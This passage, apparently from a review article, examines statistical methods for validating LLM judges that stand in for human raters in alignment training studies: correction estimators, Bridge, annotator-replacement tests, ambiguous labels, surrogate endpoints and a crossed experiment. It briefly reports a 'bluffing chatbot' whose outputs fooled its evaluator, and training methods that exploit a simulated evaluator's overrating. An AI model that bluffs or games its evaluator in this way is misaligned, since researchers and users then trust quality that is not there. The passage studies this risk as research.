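The limit on savings is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on a multiple-choice test. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the savings, but they stayed below half when the model being judged was about as good as the judge or better.

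They also show why even an accurate judge may need correcting. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and Model B gets the same 80 plus fifteen more. The judge marks each of these extra right answers wrong, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. This is a serious problem for studies that use an older model to rank newer, better ones.

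### Bridge and the assumption of a shared preference

The correction gives a reliable average but doesn't identify which simulated ratings are wrong. *Bridge*, a statistical framework that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduced, attempts to correct them one at a time. It assumes that people and the model respond to the same hidden preference score, and that the model's score differs from the human one in a simple way:

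model's score = β × human score + γ × known features of the output

The features might include length, formatting or tone. β allows the model to react more or less strongly to quality than people do, and γ measures how much each feature shifts the model's ratings relative to theirs. Fitting takes three steps:

- Find the probability that the model gives each possible rating, either from its output probabilities or by asking it many times.
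- Convert those probabilities into a score, using a formula similar to the Bradley-Terry model.
- Use a small set of human ratings to estimate β and γ, then solve for the human score.

Suppose a model prefers answer A to answer B with probability 73%, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. A is 300 words longer, and based on the human ratings, the model scores an answer 0.5 higher than people do for every extra 100 words. With β = 1, the human difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so people should choose A 38% of the time.

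Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six model judges on two benchmarks and found that the adjusted ratings agreed better with human ratings. They also derive confidence intervals for γ, so a researcher can test whether a suspected bias is real. Bridge does not correct for a preference that people and models share, which is right if the aim is to predict human approval.

The human labels are essential because a judge's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an output from the judge's taste in presentation, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows. Any method that claims to separate them without further evidence is assuming how much each one affects the judge's choices. A few trusted labels can test that assumption for a given judge, feature and task.

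Bridge can fail if its assumptions are false. If the model overrates something that isn't among the features, such as an invented source, the adjusted score will usually overrate it too. The relationship may also be nonlinear. *Cheems* found that people preferred longer answers only up to a point, so a fixed penalty per word could correct moderate differences in length but make large ones worse. And if some people want brief answers and others want detail, a single human score may not represent either group, even if it predicts the average vote well.

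The basic correction needs none of these assumptions, and a researcher can combine it with Bridge. Bridge's adjusted ratings serve as the simulated scores in the formula, and fresh human labels correct the remaining error. The average is unbiased even if Bridge works badly, and if it works well, the correlation rises and the study needs fewer labels.

### A test for replacing an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can do an annotator's job. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others.

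Suppose three experts label 100 items, and the test compares the model with the first expert by how well each matches the other two. The model does at least as well as the expert on 80 items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85. (The figures total more than 100 because ties count for both.) The expert is slightly better, but the test gives the model an allowance because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. The model trails by 5 points, significantly less than 20, so the test counts it as beating this expert. To pass, the model must beat at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests. With the same percentages on only 50 items, the evidence would be too weak to show that the model beats this expert.

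Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, which is the task closest to the training studies discussed so far. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the majority 68% of the time and was at least as close to the other experts as the expert left out on 77% of items. Its failure doesn't prove it was worse than an expert. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because it becomes hard to tell whether the model or the person left out agrees better with the rest.

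A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups.

Passing either test is weak evidence that the model ranks training methods correctly, because its remaining errors may mostly favour one method. To detect this, the human sample has to include outputs from each method, and the researcher has to check the direction of the errors for each one separately.

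### When more than one rating is reasonable

All these checks use human labels as the standard, which is a problem when people could reasonably give more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons human ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and they have to pick one option even when they find several acceptable.

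Forcing raters to choose one label when two are reasonable can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not, and everyone thinks 20 of them could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people call those 20 "not toxic". Judge 1 agrees with people on the 80 clear comments and also considers both labels reasonable for the other 20, but chooses "toxic" for them when forced. Judge 2 chooses "not toxic" for those 20 but gets ten of the clear comments wrong. Judge 1 matches people's labels on 80 comments and Judge 2 on 90, so researchers using the usual check would select Judge 2, even though only Judge 2 makes real mistakes.

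In an experiment with five commercial models rating toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for ambiguity. They compare forced choices with response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it can capture the same information.

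Guerdan and colleagues warn that correction estimators have the same weakness, because they treat each human rating as the truth. If people had to choose between two equally good responses, the estimate will reflect whatever habit decided their choices. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the influence of that habit.

### Surrogate endpoints and trained models

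Even a perfect check of a simulator on single outputs doesn't show whether it can predict which training method people will prefer. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as a blood marker that stand in for an outcome such as survival. Schultzberg notes that a marker can correlate with survival across patients without predicting how a treatment affects survival.

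Suppose patients with less of some substance in their blood live longer, and a new drug reduces the substance but also damages the heart. Doctors who had found a strong correlation between the substance and survival in thousands of untreated patients could wrongly expect the drug to save lives. To find out whether levels of the substance can be used to judge drugs, they need a series of trials that measure each drug's effect on both those levels and survival.

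In a training study, the method corresponds to the drug, the simulated score to the blood marker and human approval to survival. For example, the bluffing chatbot's evaluator usually agreed with people on ordinary pairs of answers but ended up selecting worthless ones. Rating 10,000 outputs from two methods measures one gap very precisely, but it provides only one observation of how simulated gaps relate to human ones.

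Schultzberg proves that validity for individuals and validity for treatments can each hold without the other. The paper tests the idea on 183 pairs of news headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments on real readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but changes in them explained only about 2% of the variation in how much each headline change affected clicks. Because clarity and clicks are different goals, the result shows the risk of using a convenient measure but doesn't show that simulated evaluators fail in general.

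Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive but asked the model to predict clicks directly. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. Calibrating them with flexible machine-learning models closed the gap, but a simple straight-line calibration did not. Their theory requires two conditions, which in a training study would be:

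- Surrogacy: once the simulated rating of an output is known, knowing which method produced the output adds nothing to the prediction of its human rating.
- Comparability: the relationship between simulated and human ratings is the same for the new method as for the outputs used in calibration.

Training can violate both conditions. A method that optimises harder may produce more outputs that simulated evaluators rate too highly, and these outputs may be unlike anything in the calibration data. Spotify's summary of the work, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, points out that nobody can verify the conditions for a new treatment in advance, and that they become less plausible the more the treatment differs from past ones. The headline tests were also a nearly ideal case because there were thousands of similar experiments to learn from, whereas alignment researchers have human results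 for only a handful of training methods.

When researchers rely on a simulator, they stop collecting the evidence that would show when it goes wrong. Schultzberg recommends testing a random fraction of the accepted changes on people and, if needed, some of the rejected ones. In alignment research, testing rejected methods would help reveal those that were wrongly rejected.

### A crossed experiment

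A simulated training study replaces people both in labeling the training data and in judging the results. The correction estimator addresses only the judging. If two methods both learned from simulated labels, a human sample can show which of the resulting policies people prefer, but not which method would have done better with human training labels.

A researcher could separate the effect of simulated training labels from the effect of simulated judging by training several methods on human labels and on simulated labels, then having both new human raters and the simulator judge every policy.

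| | Trained on simulated labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator judges | The usual simulated study | Shows whether the simulator recognises what human training achieves |
| New people judge | Shows whether simulated training pleases people | The result the simulation is meant to predict |

AlpacaFarm was a partial version of this experiment, with results in the bottom-left cell only for PPO.

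A fuller version would include some methods that had failed in simulation. It would tune methods separately for each kind of label, since PPO's best settings differed between them in AlpacaFarm, and train each method several times so that one lucky run doesn't decide the ranking. The raters should not be people who supplied training labels, and they should not know which method produced an output. Some should have enough time and information to catch persuasive mistakes, and some should repeat their comparisons in a later session with different wording.

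The test would need 13,200 human comparisons, which is manageable. Six methods and two kinds of label give twelve sets of policies, and comparing each set with a fixed baseline 1,100 times would give a win rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. At AlpacaFarm's price of $300 per thousand, the comparisons would cost about $4,000. Expert raters, or raters given more time, would cost far more.

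However, the most important quantity is how much the gap between two methods changes when the training labels change:

change in gap = (A − B with human labels) − (A − B with simulated labels)

The change in the gap between two policies combines four win rates, so its standard error is twice that of a single win rate, or 3 points. The experiment could measure the gap itself to within about 4 points, but the change only to within about 6. Narrowing that margin to about 4 points would take twice as many comparisons. Differences between training runs would widen both margins, and more ratings of the same runs would not reduce that added uncertainty.

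If the methods ranked in the same order in the top-left and bottom-right cells, the results would favour the view that simulators suffice for comparing methods. The scores could still differ, as they did in AlpacaFarm. A match would be more convincing if the comparison included methods with close scores and methods that optimise to different degrees.

If simulation can expose failures but not certify success, methods that fail in the top-left cell should nearly always fail in the bottom-right one too, and some that succeed in the top-left cell should fail in the bottom-right one. If many methods that failed in simulation worked well with human labels, the simulated test would be harder than the human one in some way that matters, and the argument for trusting its failures would no longer hold.

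The human ratings could support the view that human judgment has no single function to copy. If the same people ranked the methods differently when the wording changed or a week had passed, by more than sampling error could explain, a simulator would have no single human ranking to match. But if two groups each gave a stable ranking and the rankings differed, a researcher could still try to simulate each group with its own scoring function.
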